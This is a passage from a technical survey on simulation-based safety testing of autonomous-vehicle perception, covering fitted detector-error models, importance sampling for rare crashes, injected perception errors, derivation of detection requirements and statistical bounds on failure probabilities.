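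To estimate the coefficients, engineers run the real detector on labelled data and match its output to the true objects. They record one row per object, with its distance and occlusion, whether the detector found it and, if so, how far off the reported position was. They then choose the coefficients that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) used this method to replace the earlier hand-chosen settings with estimates from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

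In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) checked whether a car drives the same way when a fitted model replaces its detector. They trained a small neural network to predict the errors of a LiDAR detector, a network that finds objects in laser scans. For each object, their model outputs a detection probability and a normal distribution for the position. They then drove the same routes in the CARLA simulator using either the real detector, the model or perfect perception.

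| | Real detector | Error model | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of the route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The model reproduced the number of collisions well. It was less accurate on route completion because it can't generate phantom objects. The real detector sometimes reported obstacles where there was only street furniture, which disrupted the planning. Most perception error models have this limitation, since they start from the real objects and a phantom doesn't correspond to one.

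A braking test by the same researchers shows the danger of injecting noise alone. The car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a parked car. With perfect perception, the automated car needed only 9% of its maximum braking. It needed 100% with both the real detector, which found the parked car late, and the fitted model. With a model that added random noise but never missed an object, it needed 38%, so a tester would have concluded that the car had braking power to spare. In this test, each simulation step took about a twentieth as long with the fitted model as with the real detector.

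### Importance sampling with three images

If the detector is good, random runs with a fitted model rarely end in a crash. A falsifier can find a crash anyway, but it doesn't estimate how likely crashes are. Importance sampling produces many crashes and also estimates their probability.

Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses an obstacle in three particular images, and the miss probability is 1% in each, independently of the others. The probability of a crash is 0.01³, or one in a million. Importance sampling raises the miss probability artificially, say to 50%, so one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash then receives a weight, which is its true probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling:

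weight = (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008

If 130 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, the estimated probability is 130 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or 1.04 in a million. The typical error is about 8%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 143 million runs for the same precision. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered sampling can still produce every crash possible in the original model.

But careless changes to the probabilities ruin the estimate. Suppose the run has 100 images and the tester raises the miss probability to 50% in all of them. The 97 irrelevant images then affect the weight too, and a run with 50 misses has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost all of the true crash probability comes from runs in which the detector makes few or no mistakes in those 97 images. The altered sampling almost never produces such a run, so the estimate is far too low.

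The sampler should therefore raise the miss probability only where a miss matters. Corso and colleagues give the ideal rule:

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × P(crash from s′) / P(crash from s)

Here s is the current state of the run, x is what the detector does next, and s′ is the resulting state. The original model assigns x the probability p, and the sampler uses q instead. In the example, a miss in the first of the three critical images raises the crash probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. The ideal sampler therefore samples a miss there with probability 0.01 × 0.0001 / 0.000001 = 1. A miss in an irrelevant image doesn't change the crash probability, so the probability of sampling one stays at 1%.

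With this rule, every run ends in a crash and has a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single run gives the right answer. But the rule requires knowing the crash probability from every state, which is what the tester is trying to find, so practical methods have to learn an approximation.

### Fifty-two crashes in a hundred runs

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, learned such an approximation for a detector trained on real traffic images. They argue that a simulation may not need photorealistic images if the approximation errs in the same situations as the real detector.

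The researchers ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on the KITTI collection of labelled traffic images and recorded whether it detected each of 37,498 obstacles. They then trained a small neural network, the error model, to predict this from 14 numbers describing the obstacle's type, position, orientation and degree of occlusion. Given one missed and one detected obstacle, the error model assigned the higher miss probability to the missed one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

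In the CARLA driving test, a car started 15 m behind another at 70 km/h, and the front car braked abruptly. The controller applied the emergency brakes if the perception component reported an obstacle within 10 m. The run lasted 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the researchers counted any distance below 2 m as a crash.

A second small network, the sampler, set the detection probability based on the distance between the cars. The researchers trained it over ten rounds of 100 simulations with the cross-entropy method, which VerifAI also uses. The method's threshold started among the near misses and tightened from round to round. They then ran a final 100 simulations with the trained sampler to estimate the crash probability.

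| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% miss probability in every image | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% miss probability in every image | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned sampler | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 50% sampler produced the most crashes, but its estimates were too low for the same reason as in the 100-image example. Its crashes were on average about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the error model than the learned sampler's. The learned sampler kept the detection rate between 98% and 99.9% at harmless distances and lowered it as the cars came close enough for a missed detection to cause a crash.

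The estimate corresponds to one crash in 200 trillion runs, so nobody can check it by ordinary sampling. Its standard error over ten repetitions was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and two other ways of calculating the robustness value gave estimates of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The order of magnitude is therefore fairly stable for this error model.

Whether it applies to YOLOv3 is much less certain. The model calculates the probability of each miss from the current scene and ignores the previous image. If each miss has a 1% probability, seven in a row have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, which is close to the published estimate. If a miss raised the probability of another to 90%, the probability of seven in a row would be 0.01 × 0.9⁶, or about one in 190. The average miss rate could still be 1%, so the difference would come entirely from the assumption about whether one miss affects the next.

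Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the 14 numbers leave out influences such as weather, time of day and reflections from the road. These tend to last for many images, so leaving them out makes the misses look more independent than they are.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a more general sampler that also depends on the state of the run and can vary continuous disturbances. On four test problems, it estimated failure probabilities more accurately than ordinary sampling and other importance-sampling methods. It doesn't solve the problem of memory, because an estimate can only be as good as the assumed disturbance probabilities.

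### Six kinds of error at one intersection

Researchers can also use error injection to compare kinds of error without modeling a particular detector. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the automated car had to choose a gap between them. About half of the runs were a baseline with ordinary sensor noise. In each of the others, the researchers set up one of six additional errors.

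The table compares the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. The baseline odds were about 0.01, so a value of 5 corresponds to a collision in roughly 5% of runs.

| Injected error | Change to the object list | Odds of a collision relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car disappears | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All cars within a sector of 40° to 60° disappear | 4.92 |
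| Angular drift | All cars shift as if the camera had turned by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A car appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | The list arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 s late | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | All distances change by the same percentage, up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The odds of a collision depended heavily on the layout. Turning the camera 25° to the right multiplied them by 7.2, the largest increase for any single setting, while turning it to the left had no significant effect. The odds were six times the baseline when the missed car or the phantom was first in line, and a quarter of the baseline when it was third. A delay of 0.3 s had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.6 s tripled the odds. The ranking of the six errors could therefore change at another intersection or with a planner that chooses gaps differently.

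The figures also understate an error's effect when it is present. In half of the injection runs, the error either lasted the whole run or never occurred, depending on a random draw at the start. The probability of the error ranged from 1% to 50%, so on average only 18% of these runs contained it.

This also casts doubt on a second measure, the smallest distance between the automated car and the nearest crossing car. It averaged 8.62 m in the baseline and 1.73 m less in the runs where whole-run errors could occur. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the errors would have to reduce the distance in that 18% by an average of 9.5 m, which is more than the baseline average. Something other than the injected errors must have differed between the baseline and the other runs. The collision figures look sounder, since the odds of a collision didn't rise when the error probability was only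 1% or 5%.

### Late braking for a car that reappears

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* tested automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. An attacker can cause LiDAR errors by placing specially shaped objects near the road. The researchers injected the resulting errors into the perception output instead of simulating the objects. None of the 720 runs without injected errors had a collision.

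| Injected error | Result |
|---|---|
| The car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collision in 27.3% of highway-following runs |
| A phantom obstacle appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, but no collisions with the phantoms |
| The reported distance is 20% too long | Braking starts 0.5 s late on average in highway runs |
| Detections alternate from image to image | Repeated switching between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

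The collisions happened after the missing car reappeared. The controller calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed, and it brakes when the result falls below 1.2 s. A single detection supplies a distance but no closing speed, which the tracker calculates from a series of detections. When the tracker treats the returning car as a new object, that series starts again.

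Suppose a car closes on a slower one at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The controller should brake when the gap is 15 m/s × 1.2 s = 18 m. The car needs 14 m to match the slower car's speed, so the cars end up 4 m apart. Now suppose the slower car disappears from the object list at 18 m and returns 0.4 s later, when it is 12 m away. If the controller needs another 0.2 s to estimate the closing speed, it starts braking at 9 m, and the car hits the slower one at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

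The total delay in this example is 0.6 s, the average the researchers measured. A tracker could avoid much of this delay by keeping the lost car in memory and assuming it continues at its last known speed.

The researchers also tested simpler safeguards. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the collision rate after a disappearance from 27.3% to 9.4% but increased travel time by 6.8%. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive images before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. But this rule also delays braking for a real car that has just reappeared, so testers have to inject both missed objects and phantoms before adopting it.

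Missing objects caused the most collisions both on the highway and at the intersection. Phantom objects are harder to compare because their effects differed between the two settings. At the intersection, they led the automated car to choose a different gap, and the odds of a collision more than doubled. On the highway, they made the car brake unnecessarily, which mainly endangers the traffic behind it.

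### Ranking errors by the braking they require

Running a planner for every error takes time, and early in development there may not be a planner yet. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how much effort each error would demand of the car. For a missed object that moves at constant speed, the required braking is

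required braking = v² / (2 × (R − 0.3v))

where v is the closing speed in m/s, R is the distance in metres and 0.3 s is the reaction time. At 10 m/s, a missed stationary car requires 1.1 m/s² at 50 m, 2.9 m/s² at 20 m and 7.1 m/s² at 10 m. The score for a missed object is the highest value during the gap, and 4 m/s² or more counts as critical. For a phantom, the score is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by its duration. One phantom that stayed about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds would have cost the car 7.2 m/s of speed.

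Kaul and colleagues applied these scores to three detection systems on two public datasets of real driving. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds. The scores also changed how the systems compared. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (about 36,000 against 40,000), but its phantom cars lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking.

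An error can get a critical score even when a crash was unlikely, because the calculation first checks whether the two vehicles could meet but ignores lanes and road boundaries. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical score were outside the automated car's path, and half of the critical cars were more than 20 m to the side. The scores also cover only the images in which the error is present, so they leave out any delay after an object reappears. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine, but say they don't replace closed-loop tests.

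The right ranking also depends on the planner. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that one driving system may respond badly to wrong object classes but cope well with phantom objects, while another does the opposite.

The scores have the advantage of applying to errors that real detectors have made. In one recording with ten labelled images a second, none of the detections from the detector BEVFusion matched a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds. Some of these misses may have been position errors, because Kaul and colleagues counted an object as missed if the nearest detection was more than 2 m away. Even so, an error model without memory would practically never produce such a gap. If each image had an independent miss probability of 10%, the chance of 160 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

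### Harmful errors that the network may never make

Injecting an error can show that it would be harmful, but not that the network makes it. Nascimento and colleagues found that a camera turned 25° to the right is especially dangerous at their intersection, but they didn't investigate how often cameras shift that far. In the highway study, the 27.3% collision rate is for runs with an injected disappearance, so it doesn't estimate how often cars with this controller crash.

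A fitted model reduces this problem only for the conditions it includes. Suppose a detector misses traffic cones only when they are in front of an orange car, where it always misses them, and 1% of the disabled cars are orange. A model based on distance and occlusion would learn a miss probability of 1% for all cones. In the simulator, the cones would occasionally disappear for one image, and the car would almost always avoid them. The real detector would miss them in every image in 1% of the scenes.

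Engineers have to run the network on images to find the orange car. But they can use injection to find out how long the cones would have to go undetected to cause a crash, then search only for scenes in which the network misses the cones for at least that long.

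## Turning simulated crashes into requirements on the network

If simulations show how long a traffic cone can go undetected before a car hits it, the manufacturer can give that time as a requirement to the people who train the network. Such requirements are hard to write. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) had high-level metrics for safety or traffic comfort but struggled to specify a whole perception system. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends a detection range for each driving scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing, and simulation can help to supply those numbers.

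### From every image to some of the scenes

The most ambitious requirement would be that the network is correct on every image. If N(x) is the network's output for image x, the requirement is

for every image x: N(x) = the correct answer for x

Since nobody can define that answer for arbitrary pixels, *CAMUS* uses simulated scenes instead. Let s be the parameters of a scene, g(s) the image that the simulator renders from them, and h(s) the part of s that the network should report, such as the distance to the car ahead. The requirement becomes

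for every scene s in S: |N(g(s)) − h(s)| ≤ ε

S contains every scene that the simulator can produce, and ε is an error small enough for the controller to handle. This is precise, but it demands the same accuracy for a car 200 m away as for one 20 m away. A narrower version is

for every scene s in R: |N(g(s)) − h(s)| ≤ ε(s)

R contains only the scenes in which a perception error could lead the vehicle to violate its specification, and the permitted error ε(s) can differ from scene to scene. The developers no longer have to guarantee anything about how the network performs in scenes outside R. The region of uncertainty in the emergency braking study was an attempt to find R by simulation.

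### Where a braking car must detect an obstacle

For a simple car, we can work out R by hand. The car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at a. A delay t passes between the image in which the network first detects the obstacle and the moment the brakes take hold. From that image to standstill, the car covers

v²/(2a) + v·t

The network must therefore detect the obstacle at this distance or earlier. With a delay of 0.5 s, the distances are:

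| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 11 m | 18 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 35 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 71 m | 128 m |

A network that reliably detects obstacles at 40 m is good enough for 20 m/s on the dry road but not on the wet one.

How often the network has to be right depends on the controller. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and a single detection makes the car brake to a standstill, as in the study with the cows. At 20 m/s, the car moves 2 m between images, so the camera takes exactly one image in the band from 37 m to 35 m before the obstacle. If the network detects the obstacle in every scene in this band, the car always stops in time, even if the network missed the obstacle in all earlier images. At this speed on a dry road, R contains only scenes with an obstacle in the car's path 35 to 37 m away.

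Now suppose the controller brakes only after it has tracked the obstacle for one second, and a single miss restarts the wait. The car covers another 20 m during that second, so the network has to detect the obstacle in every image from about 55 m to 35 m. The band is about ten times as wide, although only the controller has changed.

A network that reports an obstacle in every image would satisfy both versions, so it should also be required to report no obstacles when the road is clear. This second requirement is harder to narrow, since a phantom object can make the car brake anywhere. The danger of that braking depends mainly on the traffic behind. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated in *MTBF Model for AVs* that at 130 km/h, a phantom lasting one second could lead to a severe rear-end collision only if the next car was less than 20 m behind.

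The same formula gives the permitted error in a distance estimate. A car at 20 m/s on a dry road needs 35 m to stop, so if the controller starts braking when the estimated distance falls to 40 m, the network can overestimate the distance by up to 5 m. At 10 m/s, it can overestimate by almost 29 m.

### Changing the controller instead of the network

Engineers can also weaken the requirement by redesigning the controller. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) used counterexamples to do this in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*. Their program starts with a simple perception model that assumes no errors and designs a controller that is safe under it. VerifAI then runs the controller with the real perception component and searches for violations.

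The program clusters the data from the counterexamples. For each cluster, it fits lower and upper limits on the perception component's output as linear functions of the vehicle's state. It then designs a new controller that is safe for every output within these limits, and VerifAI searches again. The process ends when VerifAI finds no counterexample within a fixed number of attempts.

In one test, a neural network estimated the distance to traffic cones in front of a broken-down car. The automated car had to stop before the cones without being hit by a car following it. When the cones were detected, the controller first slowed the car to a moderate speed. It used the estimated distance to calculate braking only when the estimate fell below a threshold.

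The first controller had a threshold of 25 m and a moderate speed of 7.0 m/s. The network's distance estimate was sometimes below 25 m when the cones were much farther away, and the car then slowed so sharply that the one behind hit it. After one update, only a few counterexamples remained, and in all of them the broken-down car had almost the same colour as the cones. The final controller had a threshold of 16.5 m and a moderate speed of 7.6 m/s, and VerifAI found no more counterexamples. The final error model used 40 counterexamples in total.

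The colour problem resembles the one in the earlier traffic-cone study, but Ghosh and colleagues left the network unchanged. Their final controller ignores the distance estimate unless it is below 16.5 m. The car can still stop in time, because stopping from 7.6 m/s within 16.5 m requires braking at 1.75 m/s², and the car can brake at 2.5 m/s². At longer distances, the network only has to detect the cones in time and not report them as closer than 16.5 m.

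Their other test used a lane-keeping car with an accurate measurement of its heading and an unreliable camera estimate of its distance from the lane centre. The program increased the steering weight on the heading from 0.5 to 3.93 and reduced the weight on the camera estimate from 0.8 to 0.63. It needed only 11 counterexamples, none of which had turned up in uniformly random data.

The method's weakness is that the model sets the error to zero wherever the counterexamples contain no data. If all the counterexamples involve cones between 20 and 60 m away, the model represents the network as perfect at 12 m. The final search with the real network may reveal such a mistake, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that finding no counterexample does not guarantee safety.

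*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses safety rules for the whole vehicle to fine-tune the perception network in the CARLA simulator. This training can make the vehicle safer, but it doesn't prove that the network meets a requirement.

### How much error a scenario tolerates

In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Singh, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a way to derive accuracy requirements for a complete driving system. Their method concerns the vehicle's world model, its internal record of its own position and the objects around it.

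The tester injects an error into the world model at every time step of a simulated scenario, so each run has a sequence of errors. A sequence is safe if the vehicle stays at least a set distance from every other object. The boundary around the safe sequences, which Singh and colleagues call the safe contour, shows how much error is safe in that scenario. Engineers translate the contour into limits on the error in the vehicle's own position and into distances to the front, sides and rear within which perception must be accurate.

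A 10-second scenario with ten steps a second and five objects, each with four attributes, has 2,000 error values. Even if each had only two options, there would be about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences. Singh and colleagues suggest excluding absurd errors, such as a car in the sky, and ignoring objects that are unlikely to collide with the vehicle. They also suggest using a simulator that skips the images, which could run such a scenario in a few milliseconds. The paper describes the method but reports no experiments.

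Singh and colleagues suggest first finding the largest tolerable value of each error while all others are zero. These limits can be too generous when errors occur together. The car that starts to brake at an estimated 40 m has 5 m to spare at 20 m/s. It can tolerate a distance estimate that is 4 m too long, or an extra delay of 0.2 s, during which it travels 4 m. With both errors at once, it starts to brake 3 m too late. Singh and colleagues propose several rounds of search because errors can interact in this way.

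A contour is also misleading if larger errors are sometimes safer than smaller ones. In the flickering-camera example, a limit on the number of misses would allow runs that crash. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for arguing that a perception component is safe. It uses "hazardous misperception patterns" to connect the component with the vehicle. A pattern can describe the order and timing of misses as well as their number.

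Searching over fewer quantities is much easier. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) searched over performance characteristics of the perception system instead of individual errors. They used a closed-loop simulator to estimate which levels of performance keep an aircraft safe when it uses a camera to avoid collisions. Their search algorithm was more accurate and more efficient than the two standard algorithms they compared it with.

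### Minimum detection rates

Requirements stated as detection rates fit the way developers already evaluate networks. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis that builds on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, examines which rate to use. In its example, a car must stop at a crosswalk if and only if a pedestrian is waiting. The chapter combines a detector's error rates with the car's controller to calculate the probability that the car behaves correctly. A detector tuned to miss as few pedestrians as possible was not always the best choice, because it also made the car stop when there was no pedestrian.

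The usual detection rate counts each pedestrian separately. On the nuScenes driving data, a LiDAR detector found 64% of the pedestrians within 10 m. But detecting at least one person is enough for the planner to stop for a group. The chapter therefore also reports how often the detector correctly identifies whether any pedestrian is within 10 m. Where pedestrians were the only objects, it did so 72% of the time.

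This count is too generous, because detecting a pedestrian behind the car can make up for missing one in front of it. When the chapter divides the area into patches about as wide as a car, the figure falls to 65%. The best way to count depends on how finely the planner divides the road.

The chapter then works backwards from a requirement on the whole car, using contracts, which pair an assumption with a guarantee. For a crosswalk at a distance of d, from 1 to 10 units, the required probability of correct behaviour with a pedestrian is 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d). The analysis of the controller gave a lower limit on the actual probability:

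probability ≥ 1.58 × detection rate − 0.622

Combining the two gives the requirement on the detector:

detection rate ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and never below 0.6

The detector must therefore find about 96% of pedestrians at 1 unit and about 70% at 5 units. These targets are only illustrative, because the one at 5 units is based on requiring the car to behave correctly only about half the time. The formula can't support a much stricter requirement. Even at a 100% detection rate, it guarantees correct behaviour only 95.8% of the time, whereas the chapter mentions failure probabilities of one in a million to one in a billion as common expectations. The calculation also leaves out tracking and assumes that the scene doesn't change.

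Oboril and colleagues start from such a strict target, at most one severe collision per million hours. They estimate the rate of severe collisions by multiplying the rate of severe misses by the probability of being in a situation where a miss leads to a collision. They calculated this probability to be about 20% from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A severe miss can therefore happen at most once every 200,000 hours. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 600,000 hours of data without a severe miss, or 68 years of continuous driving.

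The model was also applied to a LiDAR detector. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector had three severe misses lasting 17 images in total, which corresponds to a severe collision every 25 minutes. Human drivers on German motorways have one about every 130,000 hours. The detector was a simple research system. The calculation also assumed that the vehicle ahead was always stationary and counted each of the 17 images as a separate error.

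The multiplication also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. If all severe misses happened in dangerous situations, there would be five times as many collisions. The traffic-cone study gives a reason to doubt this assumption, since its network failed at the spot where a disabled car blocked the road.

A minimum detection rate is also weaker than the requirement for every scene in R, because the misses it allows may all occur in the same kind of scene, such as cones in front of an orange car.

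### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (November 2026), Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues presented a method that calculates where a missed object would change the planner's action. To save computing power, their program first runs a detector on a low-resolution copy of the camera image, then examines only selected parts at high resolution.

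The program selects these parts by adding a hypothetical object to the planner's object list, at one position after another, and checking whether the planner's action changes. This doesn't require any evidence in the image that an object is there, so it can select places where the first detector missed an object.

The main experiments use a braking controller that considers objects up to 80 m ahead in a corridor 2.4 m wide. It slows down if stopping before an object would take at least 1 m/s² of braking, and brakes hard if it would take at least 3.5 m/s². At 10 m/s on an empty road, a stationary object anywhere within 50 m would therefore change the controller's action. If the car is already slowing for another vehicle, only an object within about 14 m would change the action, and if it is already braking hard, no additional object would.

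The program also re-examines the detections that led to the current action, because one of them may be a phantom. Each correction can change the action and therefore which places matter, so the program repeats the process until the action stays the same.

For two types of planner, Pham Cong and colleagues proved that the final action is the same whether the detector processes only selected parts of the image or the whole image at high resolution. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, and that the selected parts contain every object that could change the action. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, and the program doesn't check them while driving. On three driving datasets, the actions matched in 97.5% to 98.7% of images, with the detector processing about a quarter of the pixels.

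The researchers also tested the braking controller in a closed loop in CARLA, on 155 routes with three runs each:

| | Pixels processed, as a share of the camera image | Required braking episodes missed per run | Unnecessary hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution only | 4.3% | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Whole image at high resolution | 38.4% | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
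| Probing the planner | 8.1% | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

The reduction in unnecessary hard braking was statistically significant compared with both alternatives. The collision figures correspond to about seven, five and two runs out of 465, too few for a reliable ranking.

For the braking controller, a formula gives the places that matter, so they don't depend on which crashes a search happens to find. This set of places is a cautious version of R in one respect, because it includes places where an object can change the action in one image without any risk of a crash. However, the method is designed to reproduce the actions of the high-resolution detector, which can also be wrong. Probing the planner can direct that detector to the right part of the image, but it may still miss the object there.

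### From the crashes found to all possible crashes

If a perception error causes a crash in simulation, the network must not make that error in that scene when used with the same controller. Each such requirement is necessary for safety, but a guarantee needs a sufficient one, so R has to contain every scene in which an error could be harmful. A search finds only some of those scenes, so a network that makes no errors in the scenes found can still cause a crash in another.

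We can use a random search to put an upper limit on the crash rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen scenes produce no crash, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 1,000 crashes in a million scenes. An active sampler is better at finding crashes, but this calculation doesn't apply to it, and we have no simple way to estimate how many crashes remain.

The scene parameters also limit R. The band from 35 to 37 m in the braking example describes only the distance to the obstacle. If the simulator renders all disabled cars in white, "every scene in the band" includes only scenes with white cars.

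The requirement is also specific to one planner. Pham Cong and colleagues showed this by applying the regions for a car on a straight path to a planner that follows a curved one. On one dataset, the actions differed from those with full high-resolution perception in 5.4% of images, compared with 2.5% with the curved planner's own regions. A software update that changes when a car brakes can therefore invalidate an old requirement, even if the network stays the same.

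Retraining the network makes a list of misread images out of date. But if engineers derive R from the controller and the vehicle, as in the braking calculation, R stays valid, and they only have to check the new network against it.

### What a proof would need

In their emergency braking study, Dreossi and colleagues wrote that turning their search into a proof would require two things, which they left to future work. The first is a verifier that can prove safety properties of the vehicle with the perfect classifier and with the always-wrong one. The second is a systematic refinement strategy that covers the whole region of uncertainty.

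Breach only estimated the border of the region. A proof would have to show that every start outside it is safe whatever the network does, except those where the vehicle crashes even with perfect perception. Engineers would have to exclude these exceptions through assumptions, for example about the maximum speed. The always-wrong classifier would also have to represent the network's worst possible behaviour, which it doesn't in the case of the flickering camera.

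Refinement would divide the region into small pieces. For each piece, the verifier would have to prove either that the network is correct on all the corresponding images or that its remaining errors are harmless. Running the network on a sample of images from each piece would not be enough.

For a simple braking car, the vehicle part of the proof is feasible, and the stopping-distance formula already contains most of it. The images are the main difficulty, because the verifier needs a mathematical description of how the simulator turns a scene into pixels. *CAMUS* includes the simulator in the requirement for this reason, but its example is far simpler than a road. The images are black and white, each obstacle is a single white pixel, and the network must give an alarm if an obstacle is in the bottom half. Even at 9 by 9 pixels, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible images, too many to test one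 by one.

The abstract of *CAMUS* announces a formal proof for this toy network, but the text defers the experimental results to a later version. *CAMUS* also sets the danger zone by hand instead of searching for crashes, and it leaves a realistic simulator to future work.

None of the studies in this section proves the narrower requirement for a network that processes realistic camera images. The proofs for taxiing aircraft with generated runway images come closer, but they divide up the starting conditions without first using falsification to narrow them. For now, a manufacturer that wanted to rely on the band from 35 to 37 m would have to test the network on a sample of images from that band, which would give a probability instead of a proof.

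## Emergency braking and a drone: adding probability bounds to simulation tests

A search that finds no crash does not prove that a vehicle is safe, but random tests can put an upper bound on how often it fails. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification from estimation, which measures how probable failures are. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combine estimation with proof in *ScenicProver*, a tool that lets engineers reserve simulation for the conditions that no proof or sensor guarantee covers.

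### A thousand runs without a failure

Suppose a car fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.69% and n = 1,000, that chance is 0.1%. If the car failed more often than this, fewer than one in 1,000 such test series would pass without a failure. After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can therefore put the failure probability below about 0.69% with 99.9% confidence. The general formula is

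upper limit = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/n)

If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson method extends the calculation to tests with failures. At 99.9% confidence, one failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit from 0.69% to about 0.92%.

Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 6.9 million clean runs, which is why Delecki and colleagues call direct random sampling impractical for systems that rarely fail.

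The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose a car fails in 5% of snowy scenes and never in other weather. If the scenario program produces snow in 1% of scenes, the failure probability is 0.05%, and 1,000 runs without a failure are quite likely. In a place where it snows on 40% of drives, the same car fails on 2% of all drives. *Neural Bridge Sampling* describes one remedy, which is to calculate the worst failure probability over a set of distributions close to the assumed one.

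Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance, as ScenicProver does. If they recalculate the limit after every run and stop when it looks good, they will tend to stop when chance has made the system look better than it is.

### Why an active sampler gives no such limit

An active sampler chooses each scene based on earlier results, so its runs are not independent and don't follow the distribution of ordinary traffic. For example, a search might vary the colour of a disabled car across five equally common colour bands. After several near misses with orange cars, the sampler draws 96% of its scenes from the red-to-yellow band and 1% from each of the other four. Suppose the tested car never crashes in the red-to-yellow band but crashes in 10% of scenes with a green car.

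In ordinary traffic, 20% of the disabled cars are green, so the failure probability is 2%. The sampler finds a failure in 0.1% of its runs, so there is a 37% chance that its next 1,000 runs all pass. A tester who applied the formula to those 1,000 passes would put the failure probability below 0.69%, about a third of its true value. With 1,000 independent scenes from ordinary traffic, the chance of seeing no failure would be about two in a billion.

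The opposite mistake is to treat the failure rate in a search as the vehicle's failure rate in ordinary operation. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which presents a falsification method, derives the two probabilities separately. If failures occur only when the starting conditions belong to a set A, and then with probability ε, the failure probability is ε times the probability of A. The probability of A differs between ordinary operation and the search. For example, if ε is 10%, A makes up 1% of ordinary scenes and the search picks half its scenes from A, the vehicle fails in 5% of search runs and 0.1% of ordinary runs.

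Passive samplers are not all suitable either. Halton points ignore earlier results, but they follow a fixed pattern and are not independent random draws.

Weighting the results of a targeted search can make them usable for estimation, as importance sampling did for the injected errors. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines adaptive exploration with importance weights and derives a bound valid for a finite number of runs. The bound uses an empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a wider margin when the weighted results vary more.

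However, weights cannot make up for scenes that the search rarely sampled. In the colour example, 1,000 runs include only about ten green cars. Ten runs without a failure show only that the failure rate with green cars is below 50%, at 99.9% confidence. Since a fifth of all cars are green, the upper bound for all traffic can't be much better than 10%.

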